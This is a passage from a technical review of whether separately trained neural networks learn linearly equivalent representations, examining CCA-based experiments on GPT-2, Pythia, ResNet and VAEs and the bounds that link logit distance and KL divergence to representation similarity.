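Suppose one network moves each point to the unit circle, keeping its angle, while the other leaves it in place. If each class's unembedding vector lies along the middle of its sector, both networks classify every point correctly. They are not linearly equivalent, because the first network discards the distance from the origin. Yet both canonical correlations equal the mean distance from the origin divided by the root mean squared distance. For Gaussian points, this ratio is √π/2 ≈ 0.89.

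Two networks can thus reach a mean CCA of 0.89 by agreeing on every label, even if they assign different probabilities. A plot of the coordinates is better evidence than the score here, because the points for this pair would form a fan rather than a line.

It is less clear that the premise held. If the labels are a network's most probable classes, a model can always lower its loss a little further by becoming more confident, so there is no best model for the two runs to converge on. Labels drawn at random from the first network's probabilities would avoid this problem. Roeder and colleagues describe the labels as predictions, and in the 2021 version of the paper as the sectors themselves, which suggests that the labels were not drawn at random. Two networks could then both approach certainty about nearly every point, and so have almost equal outputs, without becoming linearly equivalent.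 The pair in the example does this if we make all the unembeddings longer. Comparing the two networks' probabilities would have shown how nearly the premise held, but Roeder and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

In a second small demonstration, on real text, Roeder and colleagues trained a simple language model twice on the Billion Word dataset, with only two numbers per word vector. They then fitted a linear map from one run's vectors to the other's and plotted both sets, which largely overlapped. The paper gives no score for this pair. The theorem requires only that the two models match each other, not that they match the true distribution of English, which would take far more than two numbers per word. With so small a model and so much data, both runs may well converge to the same best approximation.

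### Contrastive learning on CIFAR-10

In the next experiment, the networks learn to match top and bottom patches of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. The network f computes a vector for a top patch, and g computes one for each bottom patch in the current batch of 256 photographs. Each network has three fully connected layers of 256 units and an output of width 64. A batch of 256 candidates provides up to 255 differences between unembeddings, more than enough to span 64 dimensions.

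Roeder and colleagues found that the correlation between two runs increased during training. It also increased when they trained on more images and when they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. For the last two comparisons, they averaged over five pairs of models. The trends held for both f and g.

Chance agreement cannot explain the effect of wider layers, because the vectors compared with CCA had 64 entries regardless of the width of the hidden layers. It also does not explain the effect of more data. If the smaller training sets also left fewer inputs for computing CCA, that would have raised the scores of the models trained on less data, but those models scored lower.

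The theorem offers a natural explanation. More training, data and capacity all help a network approach the best distribution it can learn, so two networks' outputs, and hence their embeddings, should become more alike. In the 2021 version, Roeder and colleagues likewise say that too few hidden units or too little data can cause underfitting, which can interfere with linear identifiability. But they measured only the embeddings, so their experiment does not show that the outputs grew more alike. Nielsen and colleagues later measured the distance between outputs in an experiment on network width.

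Another possible explanation is that wide networks depend less on their random starting weights, which would make all their layers more alike across training runs, including layers that the theorem does not cover. Separating the two explanations would require tracking an earlier layer as well, but for CIFAR-10 the paper reports only the outputs of f and g.

The scores for f and g also don't test the theorem's conclusion that the map between the embeddings determines the map between the unembeddings. CCA fits the two maps separately, so both scores can be 1 even if the maps are inconsistent with each other, in which case the models' logits differ. One could check this without training anything new by applying the inverse transpose of the map fitted to f to the unembeddings and measuring the error.

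The 2020 version of the paper describes the CCA inputs as a subset of the training data. The 2021 version describes them as a randomly selected held-out subset of that data, which would make the test stronger.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

The four public versions of GPT-2 have widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through all four and collected vectors at each token position from the final layer and three earlier layers. They computed SVCCA for all six pairs of models, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, and averaged over the pairs. The final layers were more strongly correlated than the earlier layers. In the 2021 version, Roeder and colleagues add that the mean correlation between final layers approaches 1.0, which they call strong evidence of linear identifiability.

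The sample was probably large enough. With one row per token and 20 tokens per sentence, unrelated data would have a mean CCA of only about 0.12 even with 768 components, and the dependence between neighbouring tokens would hardly bring this close to 1.

These models cannot satisfy the theorem's premise because they differ in width. The log ratios from the proof, f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)], form a matrix with a row for every input x and a column for every output y. For a model of width m, this matrix has rank at most m, and exactly m if the model meets the diversity condition. Two models with equal probabilities have the same matrix, and therefore the same rank. So a model of width 768 and a model of width 1,600 cannot have equal output distributions if both meet the diversity condition. To match the narrower model, the wider one would need at least 832 dimensions that have no effect on its predictions.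 The larger GPT-2 models also predict text better than the smaller ones, so their probabilities are not equal.

Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to models of different widths, but their version still requires equal distributions, so it does not apply to GPT-2 models of different sizes. A correlation close to 1 between these models would be interesting, but it would show that models with different outputs have closely related leading components, which the theorem does not predict.

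The truncation adds to this difficulty. Keeping 768 components preserves all the dimensions of the smallest model but only 48% of those of the largest. Each of the six pairs includes at least one model that loses dimensions, so no score covers both embeddings in full. With 16 components, the comparison covers only 1% to 2% of each model's dimensions. These are the directions with the most variance, which may encode something as simple as how common the next word is likely to be.

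The contrast between the final and earlier layers is also limited evidence for the theorem. The theorem guarantees nothing about earlier layers, so it would be equally compatible with earlier layers that were just as similar as the final ones. The earlier layers might also score lower because they are harder to match across models. The four models have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. Their final layers are obvious counterparts, but the sixth layer of the smallest model could be matched with either the sixth or the twenty-fourth layer of the largest. A poor match would lower the correlation only for the earlier layers.

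### Two runs of the same language model

A better test would compare models of the same width that differ only in their training runs. Nelson and colleagues did this with two runs of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model from the research group EleutherAI. Its width is 768 and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so it has enough outputs for the diversity condition. They also compared two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The models in one of the autoencoder pairs differ in size.

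They mapped one model's representation onto the other's instead of computing CCA, using three kinds of map, each more flexible than the last. The permutation fit can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The rigid fit allows any rotation or reflection, plus one overall scale factor. The linear fit is an ordinary regression. For Pythia and ResNet-18 they used the last layer before the output weights, which they call the penultimate layer, and for the autoencoders they averaged the vectors for an image's patches. They report the average distance between a mapped vector and its target, divided by the latent diameter, their term for the largest distance between any two representations.

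| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | Reduction in squared error from rigid to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 24% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 89% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 79% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 28% |

The first three columns of numbers are from Nelson and colleagues, and the last follows from them if one treats the average errors as root mean squared errors.

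The errors in Nelson and colleagues' table make it hard to accept their description of the linear alignment of GPT-class models as "excellent". After the linear fit, the Pythia pair has about three times the error of the autoencoder pairs. Replacing the rigid map with a linear one lowers the Pythia pair's error by only 13%, from 0.150 to 0.131.

The error that remains after the linear fit is the relevant test of the theorem, since linear equivalence would have reduced it to zero. The small gain is not itself evidence against the theorem, because the matrix A may happen to be close to a rotation. The pattern across the table is still odd, because Nelson and colleagues' theory predicts a linear relation for the language models and a nearly rigid one for the autoencoders, yet the autoencoders benefit most when the fit allows stretching.

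#### How much of the variance the linear map explains

An error of 0.131 sounds small, but the latent diameter is a generous yardstick. A few outlying inputs can make it very large compared with the distances between ordinary inputs. The more useful comparison is with s, the root mean squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, also measured in diameters. The share of variance that the linear map explains is then roughly

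R² = 1 − (0.131 / s)².

Nelson and colleagues do not report s, but one can bound it from both sides. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen points is 2s², and no distance exceeds the diameter, so s is at most 1/√2, or 0.71. In the other direction, s must be at least about 0.150, the error of the rigid fit. The rigid fit includes a scale factor, so it could always shrink its predictions to the mean and have an error of s. (This assumes that the embeddings are centred, and again treats average errors as root mean squared ones.)

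The published figures for Pythia are compatible with a linear map that explains anywhere from 24% of the variance (if s = 0.150) to 97% (if s = 0.71). "Excellent" might be a fair description at the top of this range, but not at the bottom. The range for ResNet-18 is similarly wide, from 28% to 94%. The same calculation gives at least 89% and 79% for the two autoencoder pairs, so the evidence of a nearly linear relation is much stronger for them.

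#### What the fit can and cannot show

Nelson and colleagues computed all of these errors on the same data they had used to fit the maps, and they took the representations from the models' training data. Their description of the experiment does not give the number of inputs, n, which matters because a linear map between two 768-dimensional representations has 589,824 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. Regression on unrelated data explains about 768/(n − 1) of the variance by chance. This would be 24% with 3,200 inputs, enough to account for the whole improvement from the rigid to the linear fit, but below 1% with 100,000. Scoring the maps on a second set of inputs would show whether the improvement comes from overfitting.

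The comparison also does not establish whether the premise holds. The two runs of Pythia-160M share an architecture and a training set, but Nelson and colleagues do not report how far apart their next-token probabilities are. We therefore cannot tell whether an error of 0.131 is large or small given the difference in outputs. It is also unclear whether the ResNet-18 models meet the diversity condition. The standard final embedding of ResNet-18 has 512 entries, so the condition requires at least 513 classes. A model trained on the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet benchmark could meet it, but one trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 could not, and Nelson and colleagues do not specify the training data in their description of the experiment.

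Nelson and colleagues also aligned the models using independent component analysis (ICA), which gives an indirect test of linear equivalence. ICA finds axes along which the coordinates of a representation are as statistically independent as possible. They applied it to each model separately and then matched the resulting coordinates by permutation. If two representations are linearly equivalent and the ICA solution is unique, ICA should find the same coordinates in both, apart from order and sign, and the error should be zero. For Pythia the error was 0.202, which closes only 25% of the gap between the permutation fit and the rigid fit. The autoencoder pairs reached 59% and 38%, and ResNet-18 reached 40%. These results are only weak evidence against the theorem, because ICA cannot determine the axes when several components are close to Gaussian, so it can fail even if the representations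 are linearly equivalent.

### Newer comparisons across seeds

Two runs show little about how much the result varies from pair to pair. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes, which differ in both random seed and the order of the training data. Each size gives 45 pairs of models with the same width, whereas the GPT-2 test compared models of different widths. *PolyPythias* examines benchmark performance, intermediate representations and the course of training, and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This makes it plausible that the runs come close to the theorem's premise. But two models can have the same benchmark accuracy and still assign quite different probabilities to the next token, so stable performance is only weak evidence that their output distributions are similar.

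Other recent studies compare seeds for other purposes, so they use different measures. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trains small GPT models on three objectives, with ten runs per objective that differ only in their starting weights. The study compares each of the 45 pairs of runs per objective by correlating the two models' matrices of dissimilarities between inputs at each hidden layer. It estimates the uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time, which is sensible because the 45 pairs share only ten models and are not independent. But like CKA, this correlation can be low for linearly equivalent models, so a low value would not count against the theorem.

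*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests the narrower claim that the individual coordinates of different models correspond to each other. It compares Pythia-160M with twelve other models, including a Pythia-160M trained with a different seed, and averages over four depths. As a control, it repeats the matching after randomly rotating one model's representation. The average alignment score is 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates score higher in all twelve pairs.

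Such a rotation would not change mean CCA, so this experiment does not test linear equivalence. Its result fits the theorem, which allows two models to express the same embeddings in entirely different coordinates. It also agrees with the Pythia row in Nelson and colleagues' table, where reordering the coordinates leaves a much larger error than rotating them. The slight preference for the original axes must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the architecture or the training algorithm.

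A random control is just as useful for CCA. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses CCA to compare sets of coordinates linked to particular behaviours in different language models, then repeats the analysis with randomly chosen coordinates. In two conditions, the random sets have mean correlations of 0.22 and 0.23, but their largest correlations are 0.67 and 0.82. If a study reported only the largest correlation, readers could easily mistake such a value for evidence of a shared representation.

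### Aligning reruns in nonlinear ICA

Researchers in nonlinear ICA also use CCA to compare reruns. They try to recover hidden variables that an unknown nonlinear function has mixed together, and they check whether a model finds the same variables each time with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each coordinate of one run with a coordinate of another to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages those correlations. If the theory guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, they first align the two runs with CCA.

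Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, applied this procedure, which they took from a 2020 paper by Khemakhem and colleagues, to 480 variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE is a network that compresses an input into a short vector of latent variables and reconstructs the input from it. They trained the models on three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten random seeds for each configuration. Some of the models, called iVAEs, also received the class label of each image. A theorem guarantees that iVAEs recover the same latent variables up to a linear map under ideal conditions. The other models were VaDEs, which had to find their own clusters in the data, and ordinary VAEs, which had neither labels nor clusters. No such theorem covers either of these types.

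After the CCA alignment, all three types had similar scores, though VaDE scored consistently higher than the iVAEs in fully connected networks. Willetts and Paige ran their significance tests on the stricter MCC, which allows only reordering, and found no significant difference between VaDE and the iVAEs (p = 0.42). Ordinary VAEs scored significantly lower than both, but Willetts and Paige considered the difference too small to matter in practice.

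Unlike Nelson and colleagues, they checked their alignments for overfitting. They fitted each alignment on half of the test images and also computed the correlations on the other half, where overfitting would have lowered the score.

But the scores may be too high for two other reasons. Following Khemakhem and colleagues, Willetts and Paige reduced each pair of representations to its 20 best-aligned dimensions, although the models had 50, 90 or 200 latent variables. If two models with 200 latent variables shared 20 directions exactly and were unrelated in the other 180, the MCC over the 20 aligned dimensions would be 1, while the mean CCA over all 200 would be 0.10. SVCCA also discards dimensions, but it keeps those with the most variance within each model. Selecting dimensions by how well they match the other model makes a high score more likely.

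The other reason is the number of pairs. Willetts and Paige count 55 pairs for ten seeds, but ten runs form only 45 distinct pairs. Pairing each run with itself as well gives 55. If the averages include these self-pairs, they are too high, because every run correlates perfectly with itself. For example, a true average of 0.60 would become 0.67.

Neither problem obviously affects one type of model more than another, so the comparison between types is more reliable than the scores themselves. This comparison provides a control that Roeder and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments lack, because every model in those experiments belongs to the family the theorem covers. Autoencoders without an identifiability guarantee agreed across reruns about as well as those with one. A shared architecture, training method and dataset can therefore produce high correlations between reruns even when no identifiability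 theorem applies.

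## Models with nearly equal outputs and different representations

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs, so a mean CCA of 0.9 between two runs does not contradict the theorem. The score could be as high as the difference in outputs allows, or surprisingly low. To tell which, we need to know how far mean CCA can fall when two models' outputs differ by a given amount.

The answer depends on how one measures the difference. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that mean CCA can be low however small the KL divergence is. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues showed that another measure, the logit distance, does set a minimum for mean CCA. In both papers, the KL divergence between two models is an average over inputs x of

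Σ p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ), where the sum runs over all outputs y.

### Swapping classes without changing the predictions

The 2025 proof constructs pairs of models that have nearly equal outputs but whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. It starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. For each input, the model predicts the output whose unembedding is closest in angle to the input's embedding.

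The second model uses the same unembedding vectors but assigns them to different outputs. Its embeddings move to match. Each one keeps its length and its angle to the unembedding of the predicted output, so a cluster of inputs follows its output to the new position. The last step is to increase ρ in both models while leaving the embeddings where they are. (This version needs at least m + 2 outputs. The proof has a separate construction for m + 1.)

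For example, a classifier with embeddings of width 2 might place all cats at (1, 0), all dogs at (0, 1), all birds at (−1, 0) and all fish at (0, −1), with unembeddings that are ρ times these vectors. A second model swaps the vectors for cats and dogs. No linear map connects the two models, because linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors. The embeddings of cats and birds are opposites in the first model but not in the second, where they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the four animals are equally common, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and mean CCA is 0.5.

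Both models give "cat" the logit ρ for a picture of a cat, and "dog" the logit 0. They differ only in the other two logits: the first model gives "fish" 0 and "bird" −ρ, and the second does the reverse. When ρ = 3, both models give the right animal a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. When ρ = 12, the probability is 99.999% and the KL divergence is 0.00007. Mean CCA is 0.5 in both cases, because the embeddings do not change with ρ.

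The KL divergence falls because it multiplies each log ratio by the probability of the output. The log ratios for "bird" and "fish" grow in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities of these outputs shrink exponentially. But only these unlikely outputs show how the two models arrange the animals differently.

Other permutations remove the linear relation entirely. If five classes are spaced evenly around a circle, doubling each class's angle permutes the classes and makes both canonical correlations 0. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair with a mean CCA close to zero and measured it at six values of ρ.

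| Length of the unembeddings, ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

It follows that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still be far from linearly equivalent. Roeder and colleagues' simulation with eighteen sectors probably used labels of this kind, so the high correlation they found there must depend on the networks or the training algorithm as well as on the loss.

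The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. For evidence of that, Nielsen and colleagues turned to image classifiers.

### Two classifiers with the same loss

In one experiment, networks with embeddings of width 2 were trained on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 computed the embeddings and a small network computed the unembeddings. Images with the same label formed clusters. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but the order of the clusters varied. In one model the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between them was only 0.55.

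Some clusters have changed places in this pair, as in the construction, but the two models' outputs are not close. The KL divergence between them is 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, almost as large as the test losses. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. The pair therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, and its low correlation is unsurprising. The pair does show that equal losses are poor evidence of equal outputs, since two models can have the same loss but make different errors.

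The narrow embeddings also make reordering more harmful than it would be in a typical classifier. Most reorderings of ten clusters around a circle are not linear. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far from one another, and then a rotation or reflection can undo any reordering. Language models are more like the circle, because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

### A first distance that controls the embeddings

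Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a measure of output difference that would limit how much the embeddings can differ. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares log probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities. For each output y, each model's log p(y|x) is divided by the standard deviation, across inputs, of that model's log ratio log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), where y₀ is a reference output. The next step is to compute the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scaled values. The distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations over all outputs, or over all inputs when the roles of inputs and outputs are swapped.

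Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of longer unembeddings. For the six pairs in the table, the distance stays between 1.316 and 1.318 while the KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude.

If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2mε, where m is the width of the representations. To compute the dissimilarity, one expresses each embedding through its log ratios, standardises every coordinate, and measures how strongly the two models' coordinates covary. Because the dissimilarity always lies between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for a width of 2 and 0.00065 for a width of 768. The CIFAR-10 pair has a distance of about 1.55, which is far too large for the bound to be informative.

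#### Wider networks

In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues tested whether wider networks have more similar outputs, which Roeder and colleagues' experiment on width had left open. The inputs were again points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, each consisting of two opposite slices of the plane. They trained networks with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, using twenty random seeds for each width, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate.

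As the networks got wider, the mean and spread of the log-likelihood variance distance between runs fell, and the embeddings became more similar. Distance and embedding similarity also seemed related at distances too large for the bound to apply. Filtering by accuracy probably made the effect of width look smaller than it is, because with six classes the filter removed four of the twenty narrowest networks and none of the widest.

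This supports the theorem's explanation of Roeder and colleagues' result on width, but weaker dependence on starting weights could still have made both outputs and embeddings more alike.

### The logit distance

The measure in the 2026 paper is simpler. Subtract from each logit the average logit for the same input, so that the logits of every input sum to zero. The squared logit distance d² is then the average over inputs of

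Σ (u(y) − u′(y))², where u(y) and u′(y) are the two models' centred logits for output y.

The centred logit of y equals log p(y|x) minus the average of log p(z|x) over all outputs z, so the output probabilities are enough to calculate the distance d. This distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example with four animals, d is √2 times ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 17.0 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.00007.

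Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m μₘ).

Here μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₘ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. They are the variances of the logits across inputs along m perpendicular directions. A stretch of the embeddings doesn't change the logits, so it doesn't change these variances. The same bound holds for the mean CCA of the unembeddings.

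The bound therefore depends on the size of d² relative to the logit variances. In the example with four animals, both variances are ρ² and d² is 2ρ², so the bound is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0 for every ρ. The bound is loose here, since the true mean CCA is 0.5, but longer unembeddings cannot make the two models look more similar than they are.

#### The role of the smallest variance

A direction with a small logit variance has little effect on the outputs, so two models can differ completely along it with little increase in logit distance. Mean CCA still gives it the same weight as any other direction. The theorem's diversity condition requires all m variances to be above zero, and a model with a very small μₘ is close to violating it.

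The paper also proves a finer inequality that uses all the variances:

Σ (1 − ρᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ d²,

with the correlations ρᵢ and the variances both in decreasing order. (For the embeddings, it uses correlations computed without subtracting the mean, and the paper notes that the result extends to ordinary ones with minor changes.)

Suppose that m = 100 and d² = 0.5, and that 99 of the logit variances are 1 and the last is 0.01. The simple bound on mean CCA is 1 − 0.5/(100 × 0.01) = 0.5. But reducing the weak direction's correlation to 0 uses only 0.01 of the 0.5, and the remaining 0.49 can lower one other correlation no lower than 0.71. The finer inequality therefore gives a mean CCA of at least 0.987.

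Suppose instead that 50 of the variances are 0.01. The models can lose all 50 directions within the same d², and mean CCA can be as low as 0.5, even though those directions account for only 1% of the logit variance. Two models that differ in half of the directions that matter could also score 0.5, so one needs the logit variances to tell the two cases apart.

#### Checking the map as well as the correlation

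CCA does not check that the maps for the embeddings and the unembeddings are consistent, so Nielsen and colleagues define a second measure of dissimilarity, d_rep. For each choice of a reference output and m other outputs, they calculate the matrix A from the two models' unembeddings, as in the proof of the theorem, and find the average squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x). d_rep is the square root of the mean of these values over all possible choices. It is zero only if the two models have equal outputs.

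The logit distance limits this measure too:

d_rep ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) · d / σ,

where k is the number of outputs and σ is the smallest singular value among all the matrices L that one can form from the first model's unembeddings. A nearly singular L makes the bound large, which is the problem that Roeder and colleagues had raised and left open.

The measure depends on the scale of the embeddings, so its values are not comparable across datasets. The number of possible choices also grows very fast, reaching about 5 × 10³⁰ with 100 classes and a width of 50, so one has to work with a sample.

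### What KL divergence can guarantee

A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the KL divergence. The reverse needs an extra assumption. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ for every input, and τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

For τ = 0.00001, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is 4 × 132.5 / 0.00001, or about 53 million. This value of τ is high for a language model. With 50,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.00002, so the least likely token's probability cannot be higher than that.

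Together, the two bounds guarantee little. For a width of 768, a smallest logit variance of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.1, they show only that d² is at most 5.3 million and mean CCA is at least −6,900. The KL divergence would have to be below 0.000015 to guarantee a positive mean CCA.

The bound on d² from KL divergence is useful only when the divergence is small. If all probabilities lie between τ and 1, the two models' log probabilities for an output differ by at most |log τ|, so d² cannot exceed k (log τ)² whatever the KL divergence is. The bound from KL divergence is tighter than this only when the divergence is below kτ/4. Since k probabilities of at least τ must add up to 1, kτ is at most 1, so the bound adds nothing when the divergence is above 0.25.

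The KL divergence between two models can be tiny even when their log probabilities for a rare output differ substantially. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and one model gives the rarer output a probability of 0.00002 while the other gives it 0.00001. The log probabilities of that output differ by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000004. Nielsen and colleagues use pairs like this to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, and that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, has the same weakness.

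### Training one model to copy another

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions, so it is a convenient way to produce pairs of models with similar outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to match the teacher's logits, using either the squared logit distance or the sum of absolute differences.

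The experiments used three datasets. The first is synthetic, with two-dimensional inputs, seven classes and embeddings of width 2. The second is CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, with embeddings of width 50. The third is SUB, a set of generated bird images in 33 classes, with embeddings of width 10. All three have enough classes for the diversity condition. The results are averages on test data over five teachers and five students per teacher.

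| Dataset | Student's training loss | Label accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | d_rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 | 49.5 |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 0.492 | 0.767 | 4.56 |
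| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| SUB | Squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The three kinds of student have nearly the same label accuracy, but their mean CCA differs. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits are almost linearly equivalent to their teachers. On CIFAR-100, their mean CCA is only about 0.77. The CIFAR-100 students use a different size of ResNet from their teachers. Their accuracy is also below the teachers' 0.54, so they do not fully reproduce the teachers' outputs either.

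Each SUB image also has one of 33 labels for an attribute of the bird, such as the colour of its crest. The teachers learned to predict the attributes as well as the classes, and a linear classifier could read the attribute from their embeddings with 92% accuracy. The accuracy was 72% or 75% for students trained on logits, but 6% for students trained on KL divergence, compared with 3% for random guessing. The students trained on KL divergence still predicted the bird's class slightly better than their teachers did. All the students were trained only on the teachers' outputs for the classes, so the information about attributes must have come from the relative scores of the classes, including the unlikely ones.

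These results are good evidence that the choice of loss affects the embeddings. They are weaker evidence for the claim that models with a small KL divergence can have different embeddings, because on the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits had a smaller KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained on KL divergence did. The pairs with low mean CCA therefore also had less similar outputs, in both KL divergence and logit distance, and part of the gap in mean CCA may come from how well each loss trains rather than from what it measures. A cleaner test would compare students with the same KL divergence but different logit distances.

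Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the logit distance gives the least likely outputs as much weight as the likely ones. If a teacher's scores for the unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student trained on logits will learn the noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, where tens of thousands of tokens are unlikely in any given context.

### How close the outputs of two language models are

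Researchers have measured KL divergence, but not logit distance, between language models that differ only in their random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They computed the KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities on a sample of 4,662 tokens.

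At the start of training, every run gave all tokens about the same probability. The runs' predictions converged until about step 256, as each run learned how common each token is, and then diverged until about step 2,000, as the runs began to use the context. Each run's loss fell throughout, so its predictions were improving even while they diverged from those of the other runs. The predictions then slowly converged again, faster in larger models. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

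The averages also hide large differences between tokens. The runs converged well on common words and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had begun. In a list of individual tokens, the KL divergence ranges from 0.01 to 2.87, with a value of about 0.41 in the middle of the list. The lowest value is for "ptions", the end of a longer word, which is easy to guess from context. A low KL divergence is least informative about the embeddings on easy tokens, because when both models put nearly all the probability on one token, they resemble the permuted classifiers with a large ρ.

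In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide a scale for judging KL divergences between language models. They calculated the log probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts, and estimated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across the texts, of the difference between their log probabilities. They report the results in bits per byte of text.

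| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Pythia-410M with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Two models of different types | 2.2 (median) |

The divergence between seeds is substantial, at about 14% of the texts' entropy of 0.71 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, a divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token, the unit used in the bounds above. This exceeds 0.25, the limit beyond which KL divergence adds nothing to what τ implies. It is also nearly 20,000 times the divergence that would guarantee a positive mean CCA in the example with a width of 768.

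The figure for seeds may not be typical of every pair. Kishino and colleagues left out seeds 3 and 4 because of spikes in training loss, but Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which could raise their average for the 410-million-parameter models. The estimate from whole texts uses only the probabilities of the tokens that occur in them, so, like KL divergence itself, it is insensitive to how two models rank tokens to which both assign low probability.

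Late checkpoints of a single run come closest to having equal outputs, but a test on them would be easy to pass because they share most of their training history. We would expect their embeddings to be similar even without the theorem. Comparing runs with different seeds is more informative because any similarity has to develop independently in each run.

Two runs of a language model may still have similar embeddings. For the runs of Pythia-410M, the KL divergence implies only that the logit distance is at least about 0.75. With 50,000 tokens and τ = 0.00001, the distance could be as large as 2,600. Mean CCA could be close to 1 at the lower end of this range, but the upper end gives no useful lower bound on it.

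### What to report with the similarity score

A test of the theorem on trained models should report the logit distance between them, measured on the same held-out inputs as mean CCA. It should also report the KL divergence for comparison with other studies, but KL divergence cannot replace the logit distance. The CIFAR-10 pair shows that accuracy and test loss cannot replace it either.

Interpreting the logit distance requires the logit variances μ₁, …, μₘ, because the two together give the lowest mean CCA that the proof allows. If that minimum is close to 1, the theorem rules out a much lower score, so measuring one suggests a mistake in the calculation or the effect of a step such as SVCCA's truncation. If the minimum is far below 1, a low score shows only that the premise did not hold closely enough. A high score is more interesting in that case, because something other than the theorem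 must explain why the embeddings agree.

Reporting which outputs contribute most to the logit distance would also help. In a language model, most of the distance could come from rare tokens, where separate runs disagree most and the training data provide little constraint. Splitting the sum by token frequency would show whether two models differ in their plausible predictions or only in how they rank the implausible ones.

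A tester should also compare the map A calculated from the unembeddings with a regression fitted to the embeddings. The regression always does at least as well as A on the inputs used to fit it. If it also does much better on new inputs, the embeddings are linearly related, but not by the map that equal outputs would produce. Researchers could calculate all of these quantities for the PolyPythias runs, whose weights are public.

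## Tests of the measures on cases with known answers

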